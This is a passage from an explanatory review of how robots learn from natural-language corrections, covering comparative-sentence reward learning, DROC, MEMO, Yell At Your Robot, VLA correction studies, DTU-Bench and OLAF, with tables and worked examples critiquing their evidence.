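| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| (−0.96, 0.28) | 1.56 | 0.95 |

The true cosine picks the second candidate, which is slower and otherwise unchanged. The published formula picks the slowest candidate, even though that candidate brings the arm much closer to the pan. When all the points have the same length, as here, the starting trajectory doesn't affect the published formula's choice, so "slower" always leads to the slowest trajectory in the set. The workshop paper prints the same formula, although the code may differ.

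In simulation, the team ran this procedure 100 times in each of the two environments, with 15 sentences per run. The reward rose in both but stayed below that of the best trajectories. Yang and colleagues explain that each step ignores the earlier sentences, so the robot can get stuck in a loop between good trajectories. Under the formula, "slower" could lead to a slow motion near the pan, "further" to a distant but fast one, and the next "slower" back to the first. Tien and colleagues had expected improving one feature to make others worse but didn't see this, which they attribute to their small set of 22 trajectories.

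### Sentences against pairwise choices

Learning a reward function avoids the loops because it uses all the sentences so far. The team compared it with the usual alternative, in which a person watches two trajectories and chooses the better. For each environment, they simulated three people, with three runs each. The reward learned from sentences matched the simulated person's preferences after fewer questions, and in the button task it also found the best trajectory sooner. Leaving out either kind of comparison, with the original trajectory or with other sentences, made the results worse.

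These tests favour the method somewhat. The simulated people comment only on features that the team used to build the space, in sentences from the same collection, so they never say anything unexpected.

In the user study, a real WidowX arm in front of a toy kitchen had to take a spoon from the wall without passing over a pan. The 10 participants had an average age of 24 and rated their experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5. They first improved a single trajectory with up to 10 typed sentences. Their ratings were positive, but the distribution of the number of sentences they needed had two peaks. Yang and colleagues suspect that the set of 32 trajectories didn't contain what some participants wanted.

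Each participant then taught the arm a reward function twice, once with sentences and once with pairwise choices, giving 20 answers each time. Half started with sentences and the other half with pairwise choices. After every five answers, the arm showed the trajectory with the highest learned reward and the participant rated it.

Survey scores averaged 23.9% higher for sentences. The questions asked how quickly the robot adapted, how its learning affected the experience and how much people trusted it, so the scores measure people's impressions rather than the quality of the motion. The trajectory ratings are better evidence. They were also higher for sentences over the whole session (p < 0.05), although they dipped between the fifth and tenth answers. The team attributes the dip to chance or to more lenient ratings at the start.

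Participants took 11.3% less time per answer with sentences than with pairwise choices. The saving is modest given that they watched one trajectory instead of two, probably because typing took up much of the time saved. Nine of the ten participants found sentences time-efficient, compared with one for pairwise choices. However, only six found sentences convenient, compared with eight for pairwise choices.

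In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview of the research group's work, its leader, Bıyık, makes the much larger claim that learning from sentences is almost twice as fast in real time because people need to watch only one trajectory. Answers were only 11.3% quicker, so a speedup that large would also require about 44% fewer answers to reach the same result, and the study doesn't report such a reduction. Speaking instead of typing could save more time, but the team didn't test it.

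### Choosing which trajectory to show

In all these experiments, the arm showed trajectories at random. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active reward learning and iterative trajectory improvement from comparative language feedback*, choose each one for how much the person's comment is likely to reveal. They look for the trajectory that maximises

H(sentence) − average H(sentence | weights),

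where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first part is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the person's weights.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a person caring mainly about slowness and caring mainly about distance from the pan. If the arm moves very fast but far from the pan, both kinds of people say "slower" and the robot learns nothing. If it moves fast and close to the pan, one says "slower" and the other "further", so the comment reveals which kind of person is speaking and provides one bit of information. If the motion is nearly perfect, both might pick a comment at random, in which case the robot can't predict the comment but still learns nothing from it.

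To calculate this, the method needs a model of what people say, which Tien and colleagues had already identified as missing. In the new model, the probability of a sentence is proportional to u·(e* − e), where u is the sentence's vector, e* is the best trajectory for that person, and e is the present trajectory, which now re-enters the calculation. As printed, the formula can't cover every sentence, because "faster" and "slower" have opposite vectors and one of them would get a negative probability. It works only if the list of possible sentences excludes those whose vectors point away from the best trajectory.

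In simulation, learning the reward function took fewer sentences when trajectories were chosen this way than when they were shown at random. Pairwise choices did worst, and the reward learned from them became less accurate at identifying the best trajectory even as its average predictions improved.

A 10-person study in the same kitchen gave weaker results. Survey scores averaged 8.31% higher than with random trajectories, but the ratings of the learned motion didn't differ significantly. Hirota and colleagues point out that there were only 32 trajectories to choose from. With 20 comments per session, random selection showed people many of the same trajectories.

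### The data behind the space

The team built a separate space for each robot:

| Robot and task | Trajectories | Sentences | Features used for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Jaco arm, lifting a cube | 448 | 629 | 5 |
| Simulated Sawyer arm, pressing a button | 324 | 660 | 3 |
| Real WidowX arm, picking up a spoon | 321 | 496 | 3 |

These numbers are small for training neural networks, but the 359 training trajectories for the cube task form more than 64,000 pairs. Software labelled each pair by measuring features such as speed and height and attaching a sentence that described the difference. The team wrote the original sentences by hand, and GPT-3.5 produced rewordings.

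In these experiments, the labels came from hand-designed features. Yang and colleagues stress that the networks don't require such features, which is true if people label the pairs themselves. For a new kitchen, somebody would have to either design features or label pairs.

The space works for new phrasings, at least for rewordings of the same few requests. The accuracy figures come from sentences outside the training set, and the study's participants typed their own, though the instructions they were given suggested examples, including "move faster" and "avoid the pan better". But the method handles only comments about objects in its training data, so "further from the kettle" would need new trajectories and labels.

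The team didn't test whether a space transfers to another robot. The networks would need changes to work on another arm, because the three arms supply 25, 20 and 22 sensor readings, and the WidowX has seven action values while the other two have four. A learned reward function can't be transferred without its space, because it scores points only in that space.

### "Much slower" and "slightly slower"

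Nothing in the method makes "much slower" produce a larger change than "slightly slower". One of the original lists of sentences for the button task contains both "Make sure to go much slower, rather than faster" and "Move slower". The software could attach either one to any pair in which the second trajectory was slower, however small the difference. The original lists don't contain "slightly" or "a bit".

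The training objective doesn't supply the missing information. The loss only trains the arrow to point from A to B, and the length term pushes every sentence's arrow towards length 1. T5 may still give the two sentences somewhat different arrows because their words differ, but nothing in training makes that difference match the size of the change.

The equations for learning a reward function could use such information if the arrows encoded it. With all weights at zero, an arrow half as long would produce half the change in the weights, and the imagined trajectory would lie half as far away. Improving a trajectory directly would need a different formula, because doubling the length of u doubles every candidate's score, so the same candidate is still chosen.

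Bıyık's overview describes another interface in which people indicate how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another. But someone can feel strongly about a small reduction in speed, so this doesn't measure the size of the change. Better labels would address the problem more directly. The software had already measured each trajectory's speed, so it could have reserved "much slower" for pairs with a large difference in speed and "slightly slower" for pairs with a small one.

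## DROC: storing corrections and reusing them in later tasks

Yang and colleagues' method stores a person's corrections as a reward function, which scores trajectories and so can't record a fact such as "this robot has only one arm". A language model can use that fact while it is in the prompt. Once the task ends or newer messages push the fact out of the model's limited input, someone has to correct the same mistake again.

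*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduces DROC, short for Distillation and Retrieval of Online Corrections. After each task, a language model summarises what the corrections changed, and the software saves the summary. The software adds it to later prompts if it seems relevant. Unlike the fine-tuning in LMPC, this requires no training, so a correction can help with the next task.

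### From the sentence to a new position

GPT-4 splits an instruction such as "Put the scissors in the top drawer" into skills and writes a short program for each one. The person watches and can interrupt. In Zha and colleagues' main example, the one-armed robot reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still closed, and the person objects, "You should open the drawer first". The robot then misses the drawer handle, so the person says "Move a little bit to the right" and then "a bit more".

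DROC handles these corrections in four steps:

1. GPT-4 decides whether the correction concerns the plan or the motion. If it concerns the plan, as with opening the drawer first, GPT-4 writes a new plan and skips the remaining steps.
2. For a motion correction, GPT-4 decides which earlier exchange it needs: the last one, the initial one or none. "Keep going" depends on the last one, while "Move right a little bit" depends on none. GPT-4 makes this choice from the correction alone, because a full history would bury the important part.
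3. GPT-4 decides whether a direction refers to fixed axes or to the object. Zha and colleagues found that people usually mean the object, so "move forward a bit" at a drawer means towards the drawer.
4. GPT-4 writes code for the corrected movement. If the distance is vague, as in "a little bit", it scales the step to the size of the object.

Suppose the handle is 12 centimetres wide and the gripper is 3 centimetres to the left of its middle. GPT-4 might interpret "a little bit" as a tenth of the width and move the gripper 1.2 centimetres to the right. "A bit more" depends on the last exchange, so GPT-4 keeps the direction and moves the gripper another 1.2 centimetres. The gripper is now 0.6 centimetres from the middle and can close around the handle. If the handle were 30 centimetres wide, the same two corrections would move the gripper 6 centimetres in total.

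The figure of one tenth is invented, since Zha and colleagues don't give a fraction. They also didn't test the scaling separately, so it is unclear how much it helps.

### What the software stores

Once a skill or plan is complete, GPT-4 receives the log of instructions, code and corrections. It first identifies what kinds of knowledge similar tasks could use, then extracts the values. For plans, these are rules and preferences, such as the user's preference for milk over Coke. For motions, they are parameters such as the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) or how far to pull a drawer, together with the object's label and visual features. The software saves all this under the task's name.

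It therefore keeps the result of "a bit more" and not just the words, which would mean little without the motion they referred to. The form of the result matters too. The table continues the example with the handle:

| Form | Example | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | Close the gripper 41 cm in front of the robot's base | The drawer is somewhere else |
| Offset from the camera's estimate | Aim 2.4 cm to the right of the estimated position | The estimate is correct this time |
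| Position relative to the object | Close the gripper 0.6 cm left of the handle's middle | The new drawer has a round knob |
| Distance to move | Pull back 15 cm | The new drawer is shorter |
| Rule | Open the drawer before picking up the scissors | The robot has two arms |

Published examples of the information DROC stores include relative gripper poses, pull distances and rules. A relative pose still works when the object moves, but not necessarily when its shape changes. DROC also keeps a list of object states, such as whether a drawer is open, so that the planner can skip unnecessary steps.

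Kwon and colleagues store pushes, which are fixed offsets to a policy's actions. How well a stored push works depends heavily on whether the same error recurs. After the team moved the base of a real robot, the robot missed its grasps in a similar way within each run of ten attempts. One corrective sentence per failing run raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions with a familiar object. In a simulated microwave task, however, 41 of 50 attempts succeeded without help. Replaying the push on all 50 fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail.

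### Finding an entry for a new task

For a new task, GPT-4 first selects earlier tasks of the same kind. In the prompt's example, the new task is to pick up a spoon, and the matching tasks are picking up scissors and a marker, not putting a mug on a shelf.

If the robot has opened one drawer by a knob and another by a horizontal handle, "open the bottom drawer" matches both entries equally well, so names alone aren't enough to choose between them. The software uses DINOv2, an image network, to compare an image of the new object with the stored visual features, and retrieves the most similar entry. When the instruction describes the object, as in "white drawer", the software can use CLIP, a network that matches text with images. Rules about the robot and the user's preferences are available for every task.

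Objects that look alike can need different treatment. A drawer that sticks may look exactly like one that slides easily, but a pull distance learned on one can't be used to determine the force the other needs. Zha and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of the paper that some retrieval decisions require information about an object's geometry or physical properties.

### How many corrections DROC saved

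The team tested DROC on a real robot arm with five kinds of motion task: opening drawers, putting scissors or tape into them, hanging a cup on a rack and picking up objects. Three of the paper's authors gave the corrections, and the same person gave all the corrections for a given task. They don't specify whether they spoke or typed.

The team mainly compared DROC with Code as Policies, an earlier method in which a language model writes robot code. Code as Policies treats each correction as a new instruction and stores nothing. DROC needed less than half as many corrections in the first round, and few or none after two rounds in which the team changed the objects or their positions. It also needed fewer corrections than three reduced versions of itself: one without knowledge from earlier tasks, one that put the entire history into the prompt, and one without image comparison.

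On the project page, Zha and colleagues list individual pairs of tasks and how many fewer corrections the later task needed:

| Earlier task | Later task | Fewer corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Open top white drawer | Same drawer, new location | 5 |
| Open middle white drawer | Open top gray drawer | 6 |
| Pick up pen | Pick up spoon | 1 |
| Pick up medium-sized tape | Pick up large tape | 3 |
| Put black scissors into white drawer | Put blue tape into gray drawer | 9 |
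| Put red scissors into top white drawer | Put black scissors into middle white drawer | 10 |

These are single examples, and the later task may have been easier. The comparison with the version that had no earlier knowledge is better evidence that memory helped.

The cup-hanging task shows why the choice of entry matters. Hanging a flipped cup took 10 corrections, while hanging an upright one, which the robot has to turn over first, took 24. For a flipped green cup, DROC correctly retrieved the entry for the flipped cup. But the page lists a decrease of only 1, which is either a very small improvement or a mislabelled total.

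The tests on plans used seven pairs of tasks, with three trials each. In one pair, a correction about heating milk taught the robot that it has only one hand, which also matters for slicing a carrot. DROC needed between 0 and 0.67 corrections per new task, depending on the type of knowledge. A version that retrieved old plans without summarising them needed between 1 and 1.5.

The results are encouraging, but the people giving corrections had built the system and knew what it could interpret. The number of corrections also doesn't measure how well each one worked. The count goes up by one whether the user says "a bit more" after a step that was too short or has to reverse a step that went in the wrong direction.

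### MEMO: merging corrections from many people

In DROC's motion tests, each task had only one teacher. MEMO, the system in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pools corrections from many people in a shared memory. It also saves code from successful attempts and uses a language model to merge related entries.

When someone corrects the robot, the model rewrites the correction without details that apply only to the present situation. For example, an instruction to put the gripper at particular coordinates to grab a handle might become "move to the door handle". This helps the stored version apply to other doors, but it can also lose how large the correction was. The model also looks for more general advice. A complaint that the arm hit the table could become a reminder to stay at a safe height, which MEMO stores under a key that all tasks share.

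After a successful step, the model turns the code into a template by replacing fixed numbers with parameters. For example, a program that opened one toaster can become a general function for opening doors, with the handle's pose and the door's dimensions as inputs. When MEMO retrieves a template, the model uses it as a reference for writing new code instead of simply running it.

Each entry has one vector for the action and one for the objects. MEMO ranks entries by

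r = (λ₁·cos_action + λ₂·cos_object)/(λ₁ + λ₂),

where each cosine measures the similarity between the new step and the entry, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much action and object count. Suppose the robot has to open a microwave. An entry about opening a toaster has an action similarity of 1 and an object similarity of 0.6, while one about cleaning the microwave has 0.2 and 1. With equal λs the toaster entry wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the object counts three times as much as the action, the cleaning entry wins by 0.8 to 0.7, although it probably contains nothing useful about opening doors.

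MEMO merges entries in the background by grouping those that share the same vectors and having the language model condense each group. The model also receives the related code templates and removes advice that contradicts them, on the assumption that code that worked is more reliable than a remark.

Twenty people gave 224 corrections as text while watching a simulated arm attempt 20 tasks. Seven of them had no experience with robots. The team then tested five new tasks, first in simulation without any corrections and then on a real arm with up to five corrections per attempt:

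| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Corrections per attempt on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 78% | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without merging | 42% | 84% | 2.20 |
| DROC–V | 28% or 40% | 60% | 2.76 |
| No memory | 40% | not tested | not tested |

DROC–V received the same 224 corrections. Judging by its name, it is DROC without image comparison, so its results don't measure the full system's performance. Christie and colleagues give both 28% and 40% for its success in simulation. If 28% is correct, stored corrections made the robot perform worse than it did with no memory. Irrelevant entries could explain this, because they also harmed MEMO without merging. On "Pour the can", MEMO succeeded in 40% of attempts without merging and 100% after merging removed advice that didn't belong to the task.

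The simulation figures need some caution, because the reported five attempts at each of five tasks should give averages that are multiples of 4%, and 78% and 42% are not. On the real arm, merging produced only one more success in 25 attempts, though it reduced the number of corrections by about a third. Some of the new tasks closely resembled old ones. People had corrected the robot while it opened a bottle and emptied a fridge, and it was then tested on closing a bottle and emptying a cabinet. The results are therefore stronger evidence of transfer to related tasks than of learning entirely new skills.

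### "Slower" yesterday, "faster" today

Stored corrections such as "slower" and "faster" can appear to conflict when they don't. Suppose an arm moves at 30 centimetres per second, and "slower" reduces this to 20. The next day the person watches it move at 20 and asks for "faster". Both remarks fit someone who likes a speed of about 25, but that preference can't be recovered from the two words alone. The memory would also have to include the arm's speed when the person made each remark.

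DROC stores the resulting values, which would help here, although the functions in its published example set only positions and the gripper, not speed. If the software saved 20 yesterday and 25 today under the same task name, an ordinary dictionary would replace the old value with the new one. Zha and colleagues don't describe this case. If the task names differ, both values remain, and the software selects by similarity without considering which is newer. Two conflicting preferences could end up in the same prompt, leaving GPT-4 to choose between them.

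MEMO checks advice against code that succeeded, which works well when only one piece of advice is right. If one person recommends turning a handle to the left and another to the right, the code that opened the door shows which direction works. The check can't resolve differences in preference, such as whether to open the door quickly or slowly, because both speeds work. The model may then drop one person's request because it conflicts with code that another person accepted.

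MEMO has a safeguard against applying a correction twice. The merged entry should contain only advice that the template lacks, so if the template already includes a lower speed, the entry should omit "slower". This depends on the language model detecting that the code already reflects the request.

Neither system is described as labelling motion corrections with the person who gave them. In a shared kitchen, one resident's "faster" could speed up the arm for another who had asked for "slower". Labelling each correction with the person and date would let the software give priority to someone's own latest correction. But "slower" may apply only in some situations, like the earlier request for more room around a full cup, so the software would have to store the situation too.

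## Yell At Your Robot: corrections as commands to low-level skills

DROC and MEMO keep a correction as text or code and add it to a later prompt. Yell At Your Robot instead sends the correction straight to a neural network that turns phrases into movements, and later uses the correction to retrain a second network. A small language model, DistilBERT, converts the sentence into a list of numbers, much as Sentence-BERT does in ChatMPC, and no large language model interprets it. Shi and colleagues tested this method on a real robot with two arms and four cameras.

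### Two policies connected by phrases

The low-level policy moves the arms. It receives the camera images, the joint positions and a numerical encoding of one phrase, such as "pick up the sponge", and outputs target positions for the joints.

The high-level policy chooses the phrase using current images and those from the preceding seconds, because the same picture can call for different commands depending on what has just happened. Every four seconds it outputs a list of numbers, and the software issues the command from the training data whose numbers are most similar. The policy can therefore choose only among phrases in the training data.

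A microphone near the robot picks up corrections. The person first says "stop", or the more polite "pardon", and then something like "move a bit to the left". This phrase replaces the high-level policy's command to the low-level policy. Shi and colleagues used the speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe their training recordings and probably used it for corrections too, but they don't report its error rate or delay.

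### How far "a bit to the left" is

The low-level policy learned its phrases from demonstrations. An operator pressed a foot pedal, spoke a phrase into a microphone, and then steered the robot's arms by remote control to carry it out. Whisper transcribed the phrase, and the software attached it to the recorded movement. A second pedal marked phrases that corrected a mistake, so the team could remove the immediately preceding faulty movement from the training data.

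The operators labelled small movements in the same way. An operator said "move a bit to the left" and then moved the arm a distance that seemed small. The procedure included no measurement, and Shi and colleagues don't report how far the arm moved after any phrase. The direction and size of the change both come from what the operators did.

Suppose operators moved the arm 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 centimetres after this phrase, all from roughly the same position. Training penalises the gap between the policy's output and the operator's. The best single output is the median, 2 centimetres, if training penalises the absolute gap, and the mean, 3 centimetres, if it penalises the squared gap. The real policy outputs joint positions moment by moment, so the distance the arm moves also depends on the camera images and on how long the phrase stays active.

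"A bit" makes the movement smaller only if operators moved less after phrases that contained it. They may well have, but no one can confirm it from the published data. The user also has no number to inspect or adjust, whereas VoicePilot has a speed setting and Hey Robot! has a reference speed.

The robot cannot be relied on to follow a phrase that the operators never used. DistilBERT encodes similar sentences as similar vectors, so "shift slightly left" might work. "Three centimetres to the left" may also produce a movement to the left, but nothing in the training ties "three centimetres" to a distance. Even some phrases in the training data had few examples; of the 104 different commands for one task, 57 occurred only once or twice.

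"A bit more" is particularly problematic because the low-level policy receives the current images and phrase but no earlier phrases, so it has no record of what "more" refers to. Repeating "move a bit to the left" is safer because each repetition starts from the arm's new position.

RT-H, a system from the same month, limits corrections to a fixed set of spatial movements. This makes the available commands clear to the user but excludes requests such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which Shi and colleagues' robot could learn from demonstrations.

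### Turning interruptions into training data

The software saves examples for retraining from two seconds before each interruption, since people take a moment to react. The team adds them to the original demonstrations, retrains the high-level policy while leaving the low-level policy unchanged, and repeats the cycle after collecting more corrections.

The high-level policy gives each command a probability proportional to

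exp(similarity/T),

where the similarity compares the policy's output with the command's numbers, and T is a temperature that it learns during training. In this invented example, the gripper is slightly too far to the right of a sponge, T is 0.1, and only two commands are plausible:

| Command | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.80 | 73% | 0.70 | 18% |
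| Move to the left | 0.70 | 27% | 0.85 | 82% |

Before retraining, the robot reaches for the sponge and misses. Afterwards it first moves to the left, without anyone having to say so.

The demonstrations already contained many corrections, but the original high-level policy rarely issued them. One likely reason is that operators and robots make different mistakes, so the demonstrations contained few images of situations where the robot went wrong. After retraining, the policy began to issue commands such as "open the gripper wider" before retrying a grasp, or "wiggle" when an object was caught on a bag.

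Retraining teaches the high-level policy when to issue "move to the left", but doesn't change how far the arm then moves. If the arm always overshoots after this command, more corrections can't fix it, because the low-level policy is frozen. By contrast, OLAF relabels past actions and retrains the policy that produces the movements.

Some corrections also shouldn't change how the robot behaves later. "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag" expresses a preference that the camera images don't show. If the team saves it like any other correction, the robot may later add extra M&M's for someone who doesn't want them.

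### Packing a bag, mixing snacks and cleaning a plate

The team chose three tasks with many steps:

- Packing a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag. The tape holder fits with only about 2 millimetres to spare.
- Scooping three ingredients into a bag of trail mix.
- Picking up a plate and a sponge and wiping 12 sticky gummy bears off the plate.

They ran 20 trials per condition. Shi and colleagues print exact success rates only for the robot without corrections and give the gains as one range for each task. Adding these gains to the first column, with a limit of 100%, gives the other two:

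| Stage | Without correction | With live correction | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item in the bag | 65% | 90–100% | 85–100% |
| Two items | 20% | 45–70% | 40–65% |
| Three items | 0% | 25–50% | 20–45% |
| One ingredient | 55% | 85–100% | 70–75% |
| Two ingredients | 35% | 65–80% | 50–55% |
| Three ingredients | 20% | 50–65% | 35–40% |
| Plate and sponge ready | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Gummy bears removed | 60% | 85% | 85% |

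The reported gains range from 15 to 25 points. The first stage could gain at most 15, so the 25-point gain must belong to the gummy bears, which is why the plate figures are exact.

The paper's introduction describes an improvement "from 15% to 50%" with live corrections and from 15% to 45% after retraining. These are probably ranges of gains rather than success rates before and after, because they match the smallest and largest gains across all the stages. Shi and colleagues' project page gives the average gain from retraining as 20%, which must mean percentage points.

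A gain of 15 points is only three more successes in 20 trials, which could be luck at a single stage, but luck is less likely when the rates rise in all three tasks. The gains are also large for the hardest part, packing all three items, which the robot never did without help.

Live correction shows how well the robot could do with a nearly perfect high-level policy, because a person can override any bad command. Even with these corrections, the robot packed all three items in at most half of the trials. The gripper may fail to grasp the pen even when a person says "move to the left" at the right moment. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress must come mainly from the low-level policy.

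Retraining took far more corrections than the few that a user might give in an afternoon:

| Task | Demonstrated movements | Corrections | Different commands in the corrections | Rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 41,517 | 2,028 | 120 | 3 |
| Trail mix | 7,008 | 292 | 36 | 3 |
| Plate | 3,236 | 348 | 27 | 2 |

The corrections amount to only 4% to 11% of the demonstrated movements, and a person gives each one by saying a sentence instead of controlling two arms remotely. But if each correction for the bag lasted four seconds, the average length of a skill, people corrected the robot for more than two hours in total, not counting the time they spent watching. The paper doesn't say how many corrections people gave per trial when they helped the robot live.

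The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research. Shi and colleagues present this as a sign that ordinary users could teach the robot. But these people also collected the demonstrations, so they knew which phrases the robot had learned, while a newcomer would have to guess.

The team also tried GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images, as the high-level policy. The prompt listed 50 useful commands, but after two or three sensible choices, the model's commands usually stopped matching the scene. For example, it issued commands to put the sponge into the bag while the sponge was still on the table, and to lower a gripper that was already touching the table.

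### Which failures one sentence can repair

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single large network that maps images and an instruction to actions. Kwon and colleagues asked what a sentence can do for such a model without retraining. They tested two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that had been trained on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. The cases they sorted by cause came from 90 other LIBERO tasks.

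Their method can repair only the failures of degree, which make up just under a quarter of these cases. A push in some direction can't supply the new target needed when the model misreads a spatial phrase or picks the wrong object, or the new plan needed when it stops after the first part of a longer task. Stopping early accounted for 5% of the cases for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5. A skill command could supply a new target, provided the low-level policy had learned the phrase.

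For failures of degree, a person writes a sentence after watching one failed attempt, and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, converts it into the brief push:

corrected action = model's action + w·φ(t).

The function φ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the time window that the sentence specifies. The weight w is a fraction of the largest step the controller allows. GPT-5 mini picks w from a range that depends on the degree modifier: 0.3 to 0.5 for "slightly", 0.5 to 0.8 for "more" and 0.8 to 1.0 for "much". These ranges give the modifiers a definite effect, whereas in Shi and colleagues' system the effect depends on the demonstrations. The team set the ranges after a few trials in simulation and notes that they depend on the robot.

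The total push also depends on how long it lasts. If φ peaks in the middle of the window, the total is half of w times the duration. "Slightly" for two seconds, with w = 0.4, gives a total of 0.4, while "much" for half a second, with w = 0.9, gives only about 0.23. A person who gets the size right but misjudges the duration can easily push the robot too far.

In simulation, the team applied corrections to π0.5 after a failed attempt and ran the attempt again:

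| Tasks | Failures | Repaired | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 training tasks | 139 | 65 | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| The 90 other tasks | 328 | 33 | 27.1% | 34.4% |

Corrections worked best on tasks that failed in the same way every time. They fixed 9 of 10 failures when the robot had to put a black bowl in the top drawer, but worked least well when it had to close that drawer, a task that failed differently each time.

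Some of the repaired attempts might have succeeded on a second try without a correction, which the team didn't test. If the nine failures on the microwave task had been pure chance, retries alone would have fixed about seven of them, given the task's 82% success rate. The correction fixed five. However, each retry began from the same starting position as the failed attempt, which may have been a difficult one. GPT-5 mini also wrote corrections from the failure videos, and these repaired none of the 139 or 328 failures in up to ten attempts. Lucky recoveries were therefore probably rare, unless its corrections made things worse.

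Kwon and colleagues conclude that the person contributes a sense of the error's size and timing. This is plausible, but the comparison used one small model with a simple prompt. They also cite early tests of a much stronger OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which handled the meaning of tasks well but misjudged lift heights and the timing of corrections.

Corrections had the same limits on a real arm. After the team moved the robot's base, a new object reduced its success at picking and placing to 2 of 30 attempts, and corrections raised this to 24. The robot failed all 30 attempts at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it completed at most one step. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, taking 40 to 80 seconds for each one in the picking task. It is therefore unclear how well other people would judge the size and timing.

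### Changing the task while the robot is moving

A correction usually arrives when the robot is already doing something else. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, tested how well VLA models cope with this. They ran 13 versions of such models on LIBERO tasks and replaced the instruction partway through, with 40 changes of seven types. The change came early, midway or late in the task, and the robot then had 300 action steps to complete the new one. The table gives success at the end of the run:

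| What the new instruction changes | π0.5 on the original task | π0.5 after the change | Best of the 13 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial description of the object | 95.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Which object to move | 98.0% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| Where to put the object | 94.4% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| How to place it relative to another object | 50.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| The required final state, such as an open drawer | 74.7% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
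| One part of a longer task | 96.0% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Several requirements at once | 90.8% | 5.3% | 19.5% |

The original and new tasks differ in difficulty, so the interruption isn't responsible for the whole drop. A smaller test in a single scene gives cleaner evidence. When the new instruction changed the destination, π0.5 and the older π0 each succeeded in all ten attempts. When it changed the object after the gripper had picked up the old one, both failed in all five attempts, although they always succeeded when they received the same instruction at the start.

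The robot's posture seems to affect which object it touches first more than the instruction does. When the instruction changed while the arm was already near one of two objects, π0.5 and another model, DM0.5, always touched the nearer object first, whichever one the instruction named. With the arm in a neutral posture, DM0.5 touched the named object first in all 40 attempts and π0.5 in 29.

A success may not mean the robot responded to the change. In 184 of the 192 cases where DM0.5 moved the newly requested object, it had first completed the old task. For example, someone who said "not the soup, the cream cheese" would see the robot put away the soup before fetching the cheese.

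None of these changes is a comparative, so the benchmark doesn't measure how a VLA model responds to "a bit further". The tested models also had no additional training for such interruptions. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, trained their low-level policy on demonstrations in which operators corrected mistakes partway through a task. The policy therefore learned many phrases in the situations where people would later use them, which probably helps explain why interrupting their robot worked.

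Jiang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining, a short script that opens the gripper and moves the arm back before the model continues with the new instruction. When the robot was already holding the wrong object, the script raised success from 1 to 19 of 50 attempts for π0.5 and from 4 to 24 of 50 for DM0.5. It also dropped the object in 49 of the 50 attempts with each model, so it would be a poor response to a correction about a full cup. When only the destination changed, the script lowered π0.5's success from 19 to 16 of 25, because the robot had to pick the object up again.

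## OLAF: retraining a policy from verbal corrections

Yell At Your Robot retrains only the policy that chooses commands. OLAF, the system that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, retrains the policy that moves the arm. It works in three steps:

1. The robot attempts a task. When the user thinks it will fail, they press a stop button and state what it should have done, for example that it should have moved left to reach the tomato sauce.
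2. GPT-4 picks a better movement for the last 15 actions before the stop, which cover about two seconds. The software relabels these actions, meaning that it replaces them with the better ones in the recording.
3. The policy learns by imitation from the relabelled attempts together with the original human demonstrations.

The user typed the corrections in all the experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest Whisper for later use.

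In the third step, training looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

log π(a|h),

where a is an action in the data and h is what the robot observed and did just before it. The policy receives two camera images and the arm's own position, but never the sentence. It therefore has to learn from the images when to go left. This is an advantage over storing "move left" as text, which would mislead the robot once the sauce is on its right.

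GPT-4 runs only between attempts, so it never slows the arm down. A call takes one to five seconds, while the policy needs less than a tenth of a second per action.

### Why the two seconds before the stop matter

As in Yell At Your Robot, the two seconds allow for the user's reaction time. The figure comes from Sirius, an earlier system with the same first author. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) observed that a single operator took two seconds to react on average.

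Imitation learning copies whatever is in the data, including the robot's own errors. On OLAF's project page, Liu and colleagues explain that a robot trained on unchanged recordings learns to make the mistake and then recover from it. Sirius avoids this by giving the steps before a stop zero weight in training. OLAF replaces those steps, so the policy also gets an example of what to do where it used to go wrong.

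Everything before those two seconds stays in the data as good behaviour. This is risky because users stop the robot when they think it can't finish the task, which may be well after the first error. If the arm moves the wrong way for five seconds before the user stops it, the policy still learns from the first three.

### One relabelling prompt

GPT-4 receives no images. In one published example, the arm has to pick up a square nut by its handle and put it on a peg. The prompt explains the axes, lists the stages of the task and then gives the situation in numbers:

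- The gripper is open and at position (−7, 7, 97).
- The handle is at (−16, 13, 83), which is 9 units further back, 6 to the right and 14 lower.
- The robot can make one of eight movements: 20 units forward, back, left, right, up or down, or a turn of 20 in either direction.
- The user says that the robot shouldn't close the gripper yet and should first move backwards to aim at the handle.

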